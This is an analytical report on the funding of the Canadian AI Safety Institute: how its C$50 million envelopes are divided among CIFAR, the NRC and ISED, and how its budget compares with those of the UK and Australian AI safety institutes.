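# The Canadian AI Safety Institute's Funding Compared with Other National AI Safety Institutes

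## The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the money promised to it

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI systems and looks for ways to reduce them. The Canadian government launched it in November 2024, a year after the United Kingdom set up the first such institute. These institutes do or fund safety research, and many also do model evaluation, which means testing what an AI model can do and what harm it could cause. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also abbreviated CAISI, so a budget figure for "CAISI" may refer to either one.

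In 2024, the federal government promised the Canadian institute C$50 million over five years. In June 2026, it promised another C$50 million, with no stated term. The two promises are easy to mistake for one because the amounts are identical.

CAISI is an office within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal innovation department. The office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), while two other organizations run the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit, funds projects that Canadian and foreign experts lead themselves. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal research agency, carries out projects directed by the government, including work on cybersecurity and work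 with other countries' safety institutes. Tracing CAISI's money therefore means looking at all three organizations. The name can also mislead, because in the English text of the launch release François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, calls it the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", which looks like a literal translation from the French.

### Four stages of a public budget

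Public money passes through four stages on its way to a researcher, and each stage produces its own figure.

The Canadian government usually announces a funding envelope, a total for some purpose over several years, in a budget or an economic statement. Departments cannot spend the money until Parliament votes an appropriation, the sum a department may spend in one fiscal year (1 April to 31 March), based on spending plans called the Estimates. CAISI's few million dollars a year are part of its parent organisations' much larger appropriations, and the Estimates need not list them separately.

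If the money is meant for an outside body, the department then signs an agreement with that body. ISED pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement, a federal contract that attaches conditions and reporting duties to the payments. CIFAR's share of the first C$50 million is C$27 million. Actual spending comes last, and the government reports it in the Public Accounts after the fiscal year ends. If spending falls short of the appropriation, the remainder generally lapses unless the government moves it into a later year.

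The amount a government budgets can be much larger than the amount it has allocated so far. The AI Compute Access Fund, which helps Canadian businesses pay for computing power, comes from the same 2024 budget as CAISI and has up to C$300 million. On 12 May 2026, the government announced the first C$66 million in allocations, to 44 projects. Both figures appear in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in the House of Commons. Both are correct, but comparing one country's budgeted total with another's allocations is misleading. For CAISI, the most common mistake of this kind would be to compare its five-year C$50 million with a foreign institute's budget for one year, which makes CAISI's funding look five times as large as it is.

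A second problem, which matters more for the 2026 promise, is that an announced sum may include money the government had already set aside. Budget 2025 proposed C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure, but ISED's note lists C$800 million of that as already provisioned, which leaves C$125.6 million. The same budget gave Statistics Canada C$4.5 million a year to measure AI and technology use, all of it from existing departmental resources.

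### The first C$50 million

On 7 April 2024 Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced a C$2.4 billion package for AI, including C$50 million for a new safety institute. The federal budget of 16 April spread the C$50 million over five years from fiscal year 2024–25, so the commitment runs to March 2029. On 12 November 2024 Champagne launched the institute in Montréal with what the Government of Canada called an "initial budget" of C$50 million over five years. All three announcements refer to the same C$50 million. Calling the budget "initial" left open the possibility of more money later but did not commit the government to providing it.

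The envelope averages C$10 million a year, but first-year spending was probably lower. CAISI launched more than seven months into the fiscal year, and a new office that still had researchers to fund is unlikely to have spent a fifth of its money in the remaining four and a half months. Neither the launch release nor ISED's 2026 note breaks the total down by year. Federal budgets include tables that show funding for their measures by year, so a figure for any single year of CAISI's funding should come from the 2024 tables, with the Estimates and Public Accounts as a check on what happened afterwards.

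ISED's note itemises the whole 2024 package, so CAISI's share is easy to work out.

| Measure in Budget 2024 | Envelope (C$ million) | Share of package |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure and access to it | 2,000 | 83.3% |
| Regional Development Agencies, for AI start-ups and adoption | 200 | 8.3% |
| NRC AI Assist Program, for small and medium-sized businesses | 100 | 4.2% |
| Support for workers affected by AI (four years) | 50 | 2.1% |
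| CAISI (five years) | 50 | 2.1% |
| Total | 2,400 | 100% |

Computing received forty times as much money as CAISI. One computing item, a secure facility under Shared Services Canada and the NRC, has C$95 million, nearly double the institute's five-year total. The NRC's part in that facility is unrelated to CAISI, as is the agency's C$100 million AI Assist Program, which helps companies build and deploy AI products.

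The 2% share is decent evidence that the government mostly wanted the package to build computing capacity. It is little evidence of whether C$50 million is a lot or a little for safety research, because supercomputers cost much more than research grants and any package that funds both will spend most of its money on the supercomputers.

CAISI seems to have received no additional money in the next two years. It does not appear in ISED's accounts of the 2024 Fall Economic Statement or Budget 2025. According to the first account, the new AI money was C$150 million over three years for the Global Innovation Clusters, which are federally backed industry consortia, and C$24 million over two years for the commercial work of the three national AI institutes. The second covers data centres, public computing and the Statistics Canada programme.

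### The second C$50 million

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. His release mentions an expansion of CAISI but doesn't say how much it will receive. In the strategy itself, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government commits to investing C$50 million to "expand the capabilities" of CAISI so that it can track emerging risks, advance technical research and evaluate AI models. This commitment is under the first of the strategy's six pillars, which concerns protecting Canadians and their democracy.

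That one sentence is the whole commitment. It gives no start date, duration, or division of the money between ISED, CIFAR and the NRC. It also omits the word "additional", so the government may have been announcing the 2024 money again.

Wording elsewhere in the strategy gives mixed evidence on whether the CAISI money is new. The strategy describes the C$700 million for the Compute Access Fund as "additional" and promises C$50 million "over five years" to modernise the federal Job Bank. The CAISI line has neither phrase, and the omission could be deliberate. But the strategy is also fairly careful to label old money. It describes the Job Bank funds, C$1.75 billion in venture capital commitments and C$159 million for intellectual property programmes as coming "through Budget 2025". If the CAISI sum were the 2024 envelope, one would expect a similar reference to Budget 2024, and there is none.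 On the text alone, it is slightly more likely that the money is new.

ISED's briefing note, dated four days after the launch, strongly suggests that the total is C$100 million. It lists the C$50 million from Budget 2024 and later describes the strategy as investing "an additional $50 million" in CAISI. This evidence has two minor weaknesses. A briefing note is not a budget document, and the talking points at the end drop "additional" and return to the strategy's wording. The strategy's text alone could still be read as promising C$50 million in all, but that reading is fairly strained because it contradicts the note from the department that runs the institute.

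Even if the second C$50 million is additional for CAISI, it may not be new federal spending. The Statistics Canada case shows that Ottawa sometimes pays for a measure by moving money within a department, and neither the strategy nor the note identifies where the second C$50 million will come from. The source hardly matters to CAISI's researchers, but it does matter to anyone adding up new federal spending on AI.

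The two documents also differ slightly on what the money is for. In the strategy, CAISI is to carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models, but in ISED's note it is to carry out "transparency evaluations". The first means testing models openly, while the second means testing how transparent they are. The Prime Minister's release uses the first phrase, so the second is probably a slip. Nearby promises in the strategy include a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, renewed funding for AI standards work and cooperation with leading AI companies on security threats. The government assigned none of these to CAISI, and the C$50 million does not obviously cover them.

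It is harder to establish how long the second sum will last than whether it is new money. Carney's release describes the strategy as a programme for "the next five years", so five years is a sensible guess, but that phrase covers legislation and investments across six pillars, and individual items may well run for shorter periods. The term makes a large difference to the annual figure. If the second sum runs for five years from 2026–27 and the government spreads both sums evenly, CAISI would have C$20 million a year until the first sum ends in March 2029, and C$10 million a year for the two years after that. If the second sum must also be spent by March 2029, CAISI would have just under C$27 million a year for three years and then nothing.

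If the second C$50 million has a yearly breakdown, it should be in the 2026 federal budget's tables of measures or in the Estimates of ISED and the NRC. BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* describes the Spring Economic Update of late April, which came before the strategy, as offering a preview of the pillars, a procurement policy for smaller businesses and little else new for the technology industry. The first budget after the strategy, the Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. The opening of its chapter on safety and sovereignty, Department of Finance Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), lists the "safe and responsible use" of AI among the things the government is advancing, but gives no figure.

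Commentary on the budget does not settle whether it includes money for CAISI. Emily Osborne of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, reviewed the budget's digital measures a week later in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026). She does not discuss CAISI, but her commentary is short and mainly concerned with how small the digital sums were beside those for electricity and forestry, so the omission is weak evidence that the budget left CAISI out. She and the press did pick out C$176.3 million over five years for a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Nichols (2026) explains in *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* that the commission will regulate privacy, social media and chatbots, and will be able to issue binding orders and fine companies up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. The commission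 is separate from CAISI, so its budget, which is three and a half times the size of either CAISI envelope, should not be counted in any total for AI safety research.

CAISI's share of the 2026 strategy's spending depends on which total is used, and the press published several. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, and Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, both put the spending at C$2.3 billion. In *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026), the smaller outlet iPhone in Canada added up the individual items and got C$2.86 billion in new spending, or C$6.6 billion including earlier commitments.

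| Total for the 2026 strategy | C$ billion | CAISI's C$50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| New spending, as reported by Riehl and Swensrude | 2.3 | 2.2% |
| New spending, as itemised by iPhone in Canada | 2.86 | 1.7% |
| New and existing money together | 6.6 | 0.8% |

Most of the difference between the first two totals probably comes from the C$500 million that the longer list includes for LIFT, a financing programme of the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada. Without it, the list adds up to C$2.36 billion. The increase to C$6.6 billion is about equal to the C$1.75 billion in venture capital money from Budget 2025 plus the roughly C$2 billion in computing investments that the strategy describes as existing.

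Since ISED treats CAISI's C$50 million as additional, it should be compared with the totals for new spending. It makes up about 2% of them, the same share as in 2024. In the itemised list, only CanCode, a C$30 million programme that teaches digital skills to schoolchildren, gets less than CAISI, and a fund for creative technology gets the same amount. The expansion of the Compute Access Fund is fourteen times as large as CAISI's funding.

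## How the first C$50 million was divided between CIFAR, the NRC and ISED

CIFAR receives C$27 million (54%) of the C$50 million in Budget 2024. The remaining C$23 million is for the NRC's projects and ISED's own office, and there seems to be no published figure for either alone.

### The agreement with CIFAR

CIFAR's share is the easiest to check because federal departments publish details of their grants and contributions. ISED lists it as agreement 515446, worth C$27 million. The agreement runs from 8 November 2024, four days before CAISI's launch, to 31 March 2029, the end of the funding envelope's last fiscal year. CIFAR's account of the launch, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), gives the same amount.

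The money is for research on "critical questions related to AI safety". ISED expects it to build knowledge and skills, get universities, companies and government working together, and give policymakers material they can use, but sets no target for the number of projects or papers. Model evaluation is not among the expected results, although The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported at the launch that CAISI's mandate includes testing models. More than half of the C$50 million therefore pays for research led by outside experts, and the other C$23 million has to cover most of any testing the government commissions.

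The C$27 million agreement covers CIFAR's whole CAISI programme, presumably including the cost of running competitions and managing projects, so researchers will not receive all of it as grants.

CIFAR also receives federal money unrelated to CAISI, through budget lines with similar names. In 2024–25 ISED paid CIFAR C$42.7 million through four lines, but only C$3.0 million of it was for CAISI, according to the transfer payment tables in *Section 18* of the Public Accounts of Canada (2025). Two other lines, worth C$28.5 million together, were for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, an older programme that funds AI research and talent. The remaining C$11.2 million was CIFAR's general funding.

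If CIFAR receives part of the C$50 million promised in June 2026, the same disclosure records should show an amendment to agreement 515446 or a new agreement. That would also help settle whether the C$50 million is new money. ISED calls it additional, but Counsel Public Affairs, a consultancy, lists it as Budget 2024 money.

### The first year's request and spending

CAISI's first money came through the Supplementary Estimates, in which departments ask Parliament for funds that were not ready for the main spending plans at the start of the year. The Government of Canada's *Supplementary Estimates (B), 2024-25* lists ISED's request under the department's legal name, the Department of Industry. ISED requested C$6,774,926, which it rounds to C$6.8 million in a briefing note for the minister. Of this, C$3,774,926 was for operating costs such as salaries and contracts, and C$3,000,000 was for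 CIFAR.

Parliament approved both parts, and ISED paid CIFAR C$2,999,545, which was C$455 less than it had requested for CIFAR. Little of that money had probably reached laboratories by the end of the fiscal year, because the first ten projects only became public afterwards, in June 2025.

The operating money is much harder to follow. The Public Accounts of Canada report ISED's operating spending as a single total, with no line for CAISI. The department had C$675.0 million available for operating costs in 2024–25 and let C$20.9 million lapse, more than five times CAISI's operating request. It is therefore impossible to tell from the total whether CAISI's office spent all of its money or hardly any of it.

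Spending on CAISI in 2024–25 was therefore between C$3.0 million and C$6.8 million, assuming ISED did not add money from elsewhere in its budget. Even the upper figure is only about two-thirds of the envelope's C$10 million annual average.

ISED's *2025–26 Departmental Plan* lists planned funding of C$6 million a year for CIFAR's CAISI programme from 2025–26 to 2027–28. The entry's heading gives the institute's name as the "Canadian Artificial Intelligence Institute", without the word "Safety".

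The plan also forecasts no payment for 2024–25, which contradicts the Public Accounts. The Public Accounts are the better source here because ISED drew up the plan before final figures for the year existed. The agreement's total also supports a first payment of C$3 million. With C$6 million in each of the next three years, that leaves exactly C$6 million for the final year, whereas a first payment of zero would leave C$9 million.

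| Fiscal year | ISED's payment to CIFAR for CAISI (C$ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 3.0 | Actual spending |
| 2025–26 | 6.0 | Plan |
| 2026–27 | 6.0 | Plan |
| 2027–28 | 6.0 | Plan |
| 2028–29 | 6.0 | Remainder of the agreement |
| Total | 27.0 | Value of the agreement |

### The remaining C$23 million

The C$23 million figure comes from subtracting CIFAR's C$27 million from the C$50 million. It is fairly reliable because ISED's plan lists the CIFAR programme as Budget 2024 money, which means the C$27 million is part of the C$50 million. If the first year's operating request also counts against the C$50 million, the NRC and ISED's office have C$19.2 million between them for the four years from 2025–26, or about C$4.8 million a year. With CIFAR's C$6 million a year, CAISI gets an average of C$10.8 million a year from the C$50 million.

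Parliament did not vote the NRC a share of the CAISI money directly in the November 2024 Estimates. The NRC's new voted money in those Estimates was C$19.7 million, and ISED's briefing note assigns all of it to the AI Assist programme.

ISED could instead transfer part of its own appropriation to the NRC, and the transfer would appear in the Estimates and the Public Accounts. The Public Accounts for 2024–25 list five transfers between the NRC and other federal bodies, with a net value of C$833,500, but none involved ISED. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Supplementary Estimates (C), 2025-26* (2026), the last spending request for that year, also has no transfer from ISED to the NRC, though the year's earlier Estimates could include one.

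The third possibility is that ISED pays the NRC for its work, as a client would. This seems the most likely, because the two bodies work together on CAISI under a memorandum of understanding and the NRC does a lot of paid research for the rest of government. The National Research Council Canada's *2024–25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) lists C$103.9 million in earnings from other federal departments that year. A payment for CAISI could easily be part of that sum, but the NRC does not break it down by project. The same report describes the NRC as leading federal research on AI safety and cybersecurity under CAISI but gives no amount for that work. The NRC may also cover some of the cost from its own budget, in which case the full cost of CAISI's work exceeds the envelope.

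ISED's Question Period note from November 2024 and a later one both describe the memorandum but do not give its value, so any split of the C$23 million would be a guess. The C$3.8 million in first-year operating money may include payments to the NRC, so it is not necessarily the cost of ISED's office alone. The surest way to get the real figure is probably to obtain the memorandum, which a member of the public could seek through an access-to-information request. An MP could also put a written question to the government.

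### What CIFAR has funded

A research council guides CIFAR's stream of researcher-led projects. According to Brooks, the council includes researchers and representatives of CIFAR, the NRC and the three national AI institutes, which are Mila (Montréal), the Vector Institute (Toronto) and Amii (Edmonton). CIFAR took its first priorities from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder. The government influences this stream mostly indirectly, by setting the terms of the agreement and through the council seat held by one of its agencies, the NRC.

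CIFAR has used two kinds of grant so far. Catalyst grants support short, speculative projects, which ISED describes as "high-risk, high-reward". The first ten, from June 2025, deal with misinformation, models that follow human values, and safety in real-world use. Solution Networks support groups that work together over a longer period, and CIFAR launched two in November 2025. One is about AI-generated material entering the Canadian justice system, where a fabricated image or recording could be used as evidence. The other is about dialect bias, the tendency of AI models to work less well for people who speak a minority variety of a language.

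ISED gives no amount for any of these twelve awards, so its notes can't be used to work out how much of the C$27 million CIFAR has committed. The size of each grant is more likely to appear in CIFAR's own award announcements.

The amount of one payment is public. On 30 July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that CAISI would contribute C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the Alignment Project. This fund, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports research on alignment, meaning how to make advanced AI systems behave as people intend. The project had C$29 million (£15.9 million) at the time, from backers that included Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Canada's contribution was about 3% of the total and less than the project's maximum grant of C$1.8 million.

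The C$1 million most likely comes out of CIFAR's C$27 million because it passes through CIFAR, though the announcement does not name the source. If so, it is just under 4% of CIFAR's agreement. It should not be added to the C$50 million as a separate Canadian commitment, or counted in a comparison of national budgets as both Canadian spending and part of the British project.

Two CIFAR headlines from 2026, listed among the related articles below Brooks's piece, carry a similar risk. In the first, from 19 February, CIFAR commits "$1M to global AI safety initiative". The amount and the description both fit the Alignment Project, so this may be the 2025 contribution again. In the second, from 28 March, CIFAR announces "over $1M" for sociotechnical challenges in AI safety, meaning problems that arise from how people and institutions use the technology. This looks like a new round of awards, and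 the subject suggests that the money comes from the CAISI programme, but the headline alone is not enough to confirm the source.

### What the NRC and ISED do with their share

ISED counts 13 projects in the NRC's government-directed stream, some with Canadian or foreign partners. They include work on detecting deepfakes, on the safe use of robots, and on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Others develop benchmarks and evaluations for AI models, so this is the stream that most clearly funds model testing. ISED does not give the cost of any project, so the number of projects is a poor guide to how the NRC's share compares with CIFAR's. A single project could take one researcher a few months or a team several years.

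The 13 projects are best read as the total in late 2025. ISED's records mark the note as received on 15 September 2025, but it describes the Solution Networks of November 2025 as already launched, so ISED must have updated the text afterwards.

ISED's own office does much of its foreign work through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links CAISI with its counterparts in nine other jurisdictions. CAISI and Australia co-lead the network's research on synthetic content (text, images and sound that AI produces). The two governments also have a memorandum on AI safety, which appears on ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page. CAISI hosted the network's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver. In Canada, it has signed a memorandum with the AI company Cohere to work together on safety research and testing.

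Most of this is staff time and travel, which ISED does not report separately for CAISI. Some of the work could also belong to either the office or the NRC. Singapore and the UK led tests of AI models in several languages, and CAISI contributed the work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. ISED presents this as international collaboration, which is its office's job, but it is also model evaluation, which is closer to what the NRC does. ISED does not specify whether the office or the NRC did the testing or paid for it.

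## How the budget compares with those of the UK and other countries

The UK plans to spend about eleven times as much a year on UK AISI as Canada's 2024 funding envelope provides for CAISI. Per resident, the UK plans to spend about six and a half times as much. Australia's institute has a smaller budget than CAISI, but the two budgets are almost equal per resident.

Getting to these ratios takes four steps:

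1. Take every figure from the same budget stage.
2. Divide each multi-year sum by its number of years, which gives an annualised budget.
3. Convert the currencies at rates from a single date.
4. Check what each budget pays for: staff, computing, grants to outside researchers or the enforcement of a law.

### Choosing the figures

The envelope is the best stage to compare, because Canada, the UK and Australia have each published one for their institutes. Figures from later stages are less complete. CAISI's first-year spending was between C$3.0 million and C$6.8 million, too wide a range for a useful ratio. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) requests UK AISI's money from Parliament as part of a much larger total. In a memorandum on its request for 2026–27, DSIT (2026) splits £15.2 billion of capital spending, which includes research, into 13 areas. UK AISI is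 not one of them, so its money is presumably in the £1.2 billion for "other costs".

UK AISI has a budget of £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, a total of £240 million for the later four years, according to a table of research budgets published in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). DSIT describes the figures as a guide and says it may move money between years and programmes. It says the £240 million is meant to maintain the institute's current operations, though a flat £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise.

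Like Canada's first C$50 million, the £240 million is a single sum that has been announced several times, so it should be counted only once. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of the government's multi-year spending settlement of June 2025, and the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* repeated it when DSIT published its table.

The British government has since promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, which it announced on 24 October 2026 in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), City AM's account of the Budget four days later, gives the same figure. The Treasury's announcement does not specify how many years the money covers, so its annual value is uncertain. If the government spends it within the existing settlement, UK AISI's funding will average £90 million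 a year over the four years. If the new money only starts in April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year for the last three.

Both countries therefore have an older sum with a fixed term and a newer one without. The £60 million and Canada's C$10 million a year are the most reliable figures to compare, though both are probably now too low.

Koopman also lists several new British programmes that sound like AI safety spending but that the government is funding separately from UK AISI. They include £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £165 million for biosecurity. Counting these programmes would mean counting similar Canadian ones too, and the comparison would no longer be between institutes.

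Australia's institute gets A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of A$7.45 million a year, and then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to a departmental briefing in the Parliament of Australia's *2025–2026 Additional Estimates* papers. Only A$3.5 million was for the first year, according to the regional newspaper Shepparton News, which leaves an average of nearly A$8.8 million for each of the next three.

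Australia's budget is the smallest of the three but the only one with no end date. Canada's initial funding runs out in March 2029, and the UK's funding settlement ends a year later. Continuing funding makes it easier for an institute to offer permanent jobs, an advantage that annual averages do not show.

### Converting and scaling them

In July 2025, the Canadian government gave two figures for the Alignment Project, C$29 million and £15.9 million, which imply an exchange rate of about C$1.82 to the pound. An Australian dollar was worth about C$0.90 at the time. Both rates are approximate, but a 5% change in the pound's value would alter the ratio between the British and Canadian budgets by only about half a point.

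Confusing US dollars with Canadian dollars is a bigger source of error than the exchange rate. A Reuters story that Collins (2026) posted as *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* converts about £600 million into US dollars, at $1 to £0.7472. The package is worth roughly C$1.1 billion, so a reader who took the headline figure as Canadian dollars would understate it by more than a quarter.

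UK AISI's £60 million is worth C$109 million at C$1.82 to the pound. The table compares the three institutes' funding relative to population and GDP, using rounded 2024 figures for population (41 million in Canada, 69 million in the UK and 27 million in Australia) and GDP (C$3.1 trillion, £2.9 trillion and A$2.7 trillion).

| | Canada (CAISI) | UK (UK AISI) | Australia (AI Safety Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
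| Envelope | C$50 million | £240 million | A$29.8 million |
| Fiscal years | 2024–25 to 2028–29 | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | 2025–26 to 2028–29 |
| Annualised budget | C$10 million | £60 million | A$7.45 million |
| In Canadian dollars | 10 million | 109 million | 6.7 million |
| Compared with CAISI | 1 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| Per resident | C$0.24 | C$1.58 | C$0.25 |
| Per million of GDP, in own currency | C$3.2 | £20.7 | A$2.8 |
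| Source type | Federal budget | Department's research spending plan | Departmental briefing for the Senate |
| Coverage | Outside grants, NRC projects and ISED's office; national computing excluded | The institute's research budget, not itemised; national computing apparently excluded | An institute inside the industry department, not itemised |
| Newer or later money | C$50 million promised in June 2026, no term | £120 million promised in October 2026, no term | A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 |

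Adjusting for country size narrows the gap with the UK, but most of it remains. The UK's budget is 11 times Canada's in total, 6.5 times per resident (the UK has about 1.7 times Canada's population), and 6.4 times relative to GDP. The GDP comparison is the most robust because each country's budget and GDP are in the same currency, so it needs no exchange rate.

Spending per resident and as a share of GDP are good measures of how much effort a country is making. The total budget is a better measure of what an institute can do, because testing an AI model costs about the same in Ottawa as in London, even though Canada has fewer taxpayers to fund it.

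Including the newer promises also changes the ratio. If Canada spreads its second C$50 million over five years, CAISI would get C$20 million a year while the two sums overlap. If the UK averages £90 million a year, the ratio would then be about 8 to 1. Comparing the UK's £90 million with Canada's C$10 million would give 16 to 1, but that includes the new British money and leaves out the new Canadian money.

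The UK also gave its institute a larger share of its AI spending than Canada did. According to Civil Service World, UK AISI's £240 million came from a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, a share of 12%. CAISI received 2% of the C$2.4 billion package in Budget 2024. Both packages included large sums for computing, so the cost of supercomputers alone does not explain why CAISI's share was so much smaller.

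### What each budget pays for

The UK figure appears to exclude spending on national computing. Civil Service World lists a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the UK's public computing network for AI research, separately from the £240 million. DSIT's memorandum also places that expansion under another part of the department, the Digital Economy Unit. Canada's C$50 million likewise excludes the C$2 billion for computing in the same budget, so the two figures are comparable in this respect. They would be less comparable if UK AISI used the national machines without paying for them, because the £60 million would then understate its resources.

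DSIT does not itemise UK AISI's budget, but staff numbers give a rough indication of how much the institute spends on its own computing. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 says the institute has over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). The planned budget for that year was £66 million, or up to £660,000 per technical employee, which is several times any plausible salary. Support staff and outside grants account for some of the difference, and computing is probably a large part of the rest.

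DSIT's table covers the department's own budget, so it should exclude the money that Canada and the other outside backers put into the Alignment Project. It probably includes the UK's own contribution, because UK AISI leads the project, but DSIT does not confirm this. Even adding the project's entire July 2025 value of £15.9 million to a single year's budget would only raise the ratio from 11 to 14.

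UK AISI also offers other grants for outside research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with awards of up to £200,000. This is a small amount compared with the institute's annual budget, whereas 54% of CAISI's funding goes to CIFAR for research by outside experts. The gap between what the two institutes can do themselves is therefore wider than their total budgets suggest.

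Without CIFAR's share, CAISI has C$4.6 million a year for the NRC's projects and ISED's office. Even if the whole Challenge Fund and Alignment Project came out of one year's budget, UK AISI would still have about £39 million (C$71 million), or about 15 times as much as Canada for work inside government. That assumption is deliberately cautious. With no deduction for grants, the UK has almost 24 times as much. This range is more informative than the headline ratio of 11 for readers interested in government model evaluation.

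The British figures may appear in different accounts in future. In July 2026 Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, said that UK AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. If the institute disappears from DSIT's tables, the reason will probably be this move, not a funding cut.

### The EU AI Office and other institutes

The EU AI Office's budget is a poor match for CAISI's, although the office often appears in lists of AI safety institutes. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act, which sets obligations for companies that develop or use AI. It can demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate those models and take action that leads to fines. Its budget therefore has to cover lawyers and investigators as well as researchers.

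The EU office is a regulator, whereas CAISI and UK AISI cannot order companies to do anything. A larger budget for the EU office would therefore be weak evidence that Europe does more safety research than Canada. Dividing that budget by the EU's population would also miss part of what Europeans pay, because some of the 27 countries the office serves fund their own AI bodies. The planned Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which will also be a regulator, would be a closer but still imperfect Canadian counterpart to the EU office.

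Three budgets are too few to rank Canada among all the national institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the institutes in Singapore, Japan and South Korea are closer matches to Canada's institute than the EU office is, because research and testing are central to their work. However, their funding is hard to isolate because each institute is housed in a larger organization. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, and Japan's and South Korea's belong to public technology agencies. A host organization's total AI budget would overstate its institute's funding, while the institute's own budget line could leave out staff whom the host pays.

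### A comparison in the Australian Senate

At an Australian Senate hearing, most likely in February 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia's new institute would receive modest funding compared with its peers in the UK and Canada. Shepparton News, which reported the exchange, put the budgets at $29.9 million over four years for Australia, $120 million a year for the UK, and $50 million over five years for Canada. The newspaper gives these figures in its own words, so they may not be exactly what Pocock said.

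The report's three figures are not all in the same currency, although it marks them all with a plain dollar sign. The Canadian figure is the unconverted C$50 million envelope, worth about A$56 million. The British figure seems to be in Australian dollars, since £60 million is about A$122 million. It is unrelated to the £120 million that the UK announced in October 2026. The Australian total is A$0.1 million higher than the official one, a negligible difference.

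Mixing budget periods distorts the comparison more. The newspaper states each period correctly, but a reader who looks only at the amounts would conclude that the UK spends four times as much as Australia and a little over twice as much as Canada. Australia has A$7.45 million a year, Canada about A$11 million and the UK about A$122 million, so the UK spends about 16 times as much as Australia and 11 times as much as Canada.

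Canada's budget is 1.7 times Australia's when the raw amounts are compared, and 1.5 times after adjusting for currency and the number of years covered. The two ratios are close because the errors in the raw comparison partly cancel. Leaving the C$50 million unconverted makes Canada's budget look smaller, while comparing five years of Canadian funding with four years of Australian funding makes it look larger.

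Pocock was right that the UK and Canadian institutes both have more money than Australia's. His case is much stronger for the UK than the printed amounts suggest, but it is fairly weak for Canada, because the difference is about A$3.7 million a year and disappears after adjusting for population. Australia's A$3.5 million for its first year is close to the lower end of what Canada spent on CAISI in its own first year, though small beside the budget of the established British institute.

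Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation, did not dispute the figures in the reported exchange. He called the funding a "substantial investment" and described the institute as one element of a three-part national AI plan. He said the institute would advise the government, not regulate, and was still recruiting. He also argued that Australia had set up its institute much like the British and Canadian ones, inside the relevant department.

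That last point was broadly accurate at the time, but it was about structure, and Pocock had asked about money. It also left out the fact that CAISI sends more than half of its money outside government, a difference that affects the budgets. Ayres also argued that the institutes would "get stronger and better over time". The budget supports this only for the first few years. Funding rises from A$3.5 million to an average of nearly A$8.8 million, then settles at A$7.9 million from 2029–30, so any growth after that would need a new government decision.

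## Whether the funding is enough for the work

CAISI funds academic research, tests AI models and advises the government. Its funding of about C$10 million a year looks adequate for the grants and advice, but too small for testing frontier models (the most capable ones) across several kinds of risk unless other countries do much of that testing.

### Funding academic research

Grants are a cheap way for a government to get safety research, because universities and the national AI institutes already pay many of the researchers. CIFAR needs money for the awards and a small staff to run the competitions. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that a Catalyst project typically gets C$100,000 for up to a year and a Solution Network up to C$700,000 over two or three years. The first ten Catalyst projects got C$100,000 each, according to iNFOnews'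 *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

The twelve awards that ISED lists cost at most C$2.4 million. Canada's C$1 million for the Alignment Project brings the total to at most C$3.4 million, about 13% of CIFAR's C$27 million. CIFAR also has other costs, such as helping the three national institutes hire staff scientists to work on safety (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). Even so, the awards up to the end of 2025 give little sign that CIFAR was running out of grant money.

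A C$100,000 Catalyst grant is probably less than a federal researcher costs for a year, so it can start a project but won't sustain a research group.

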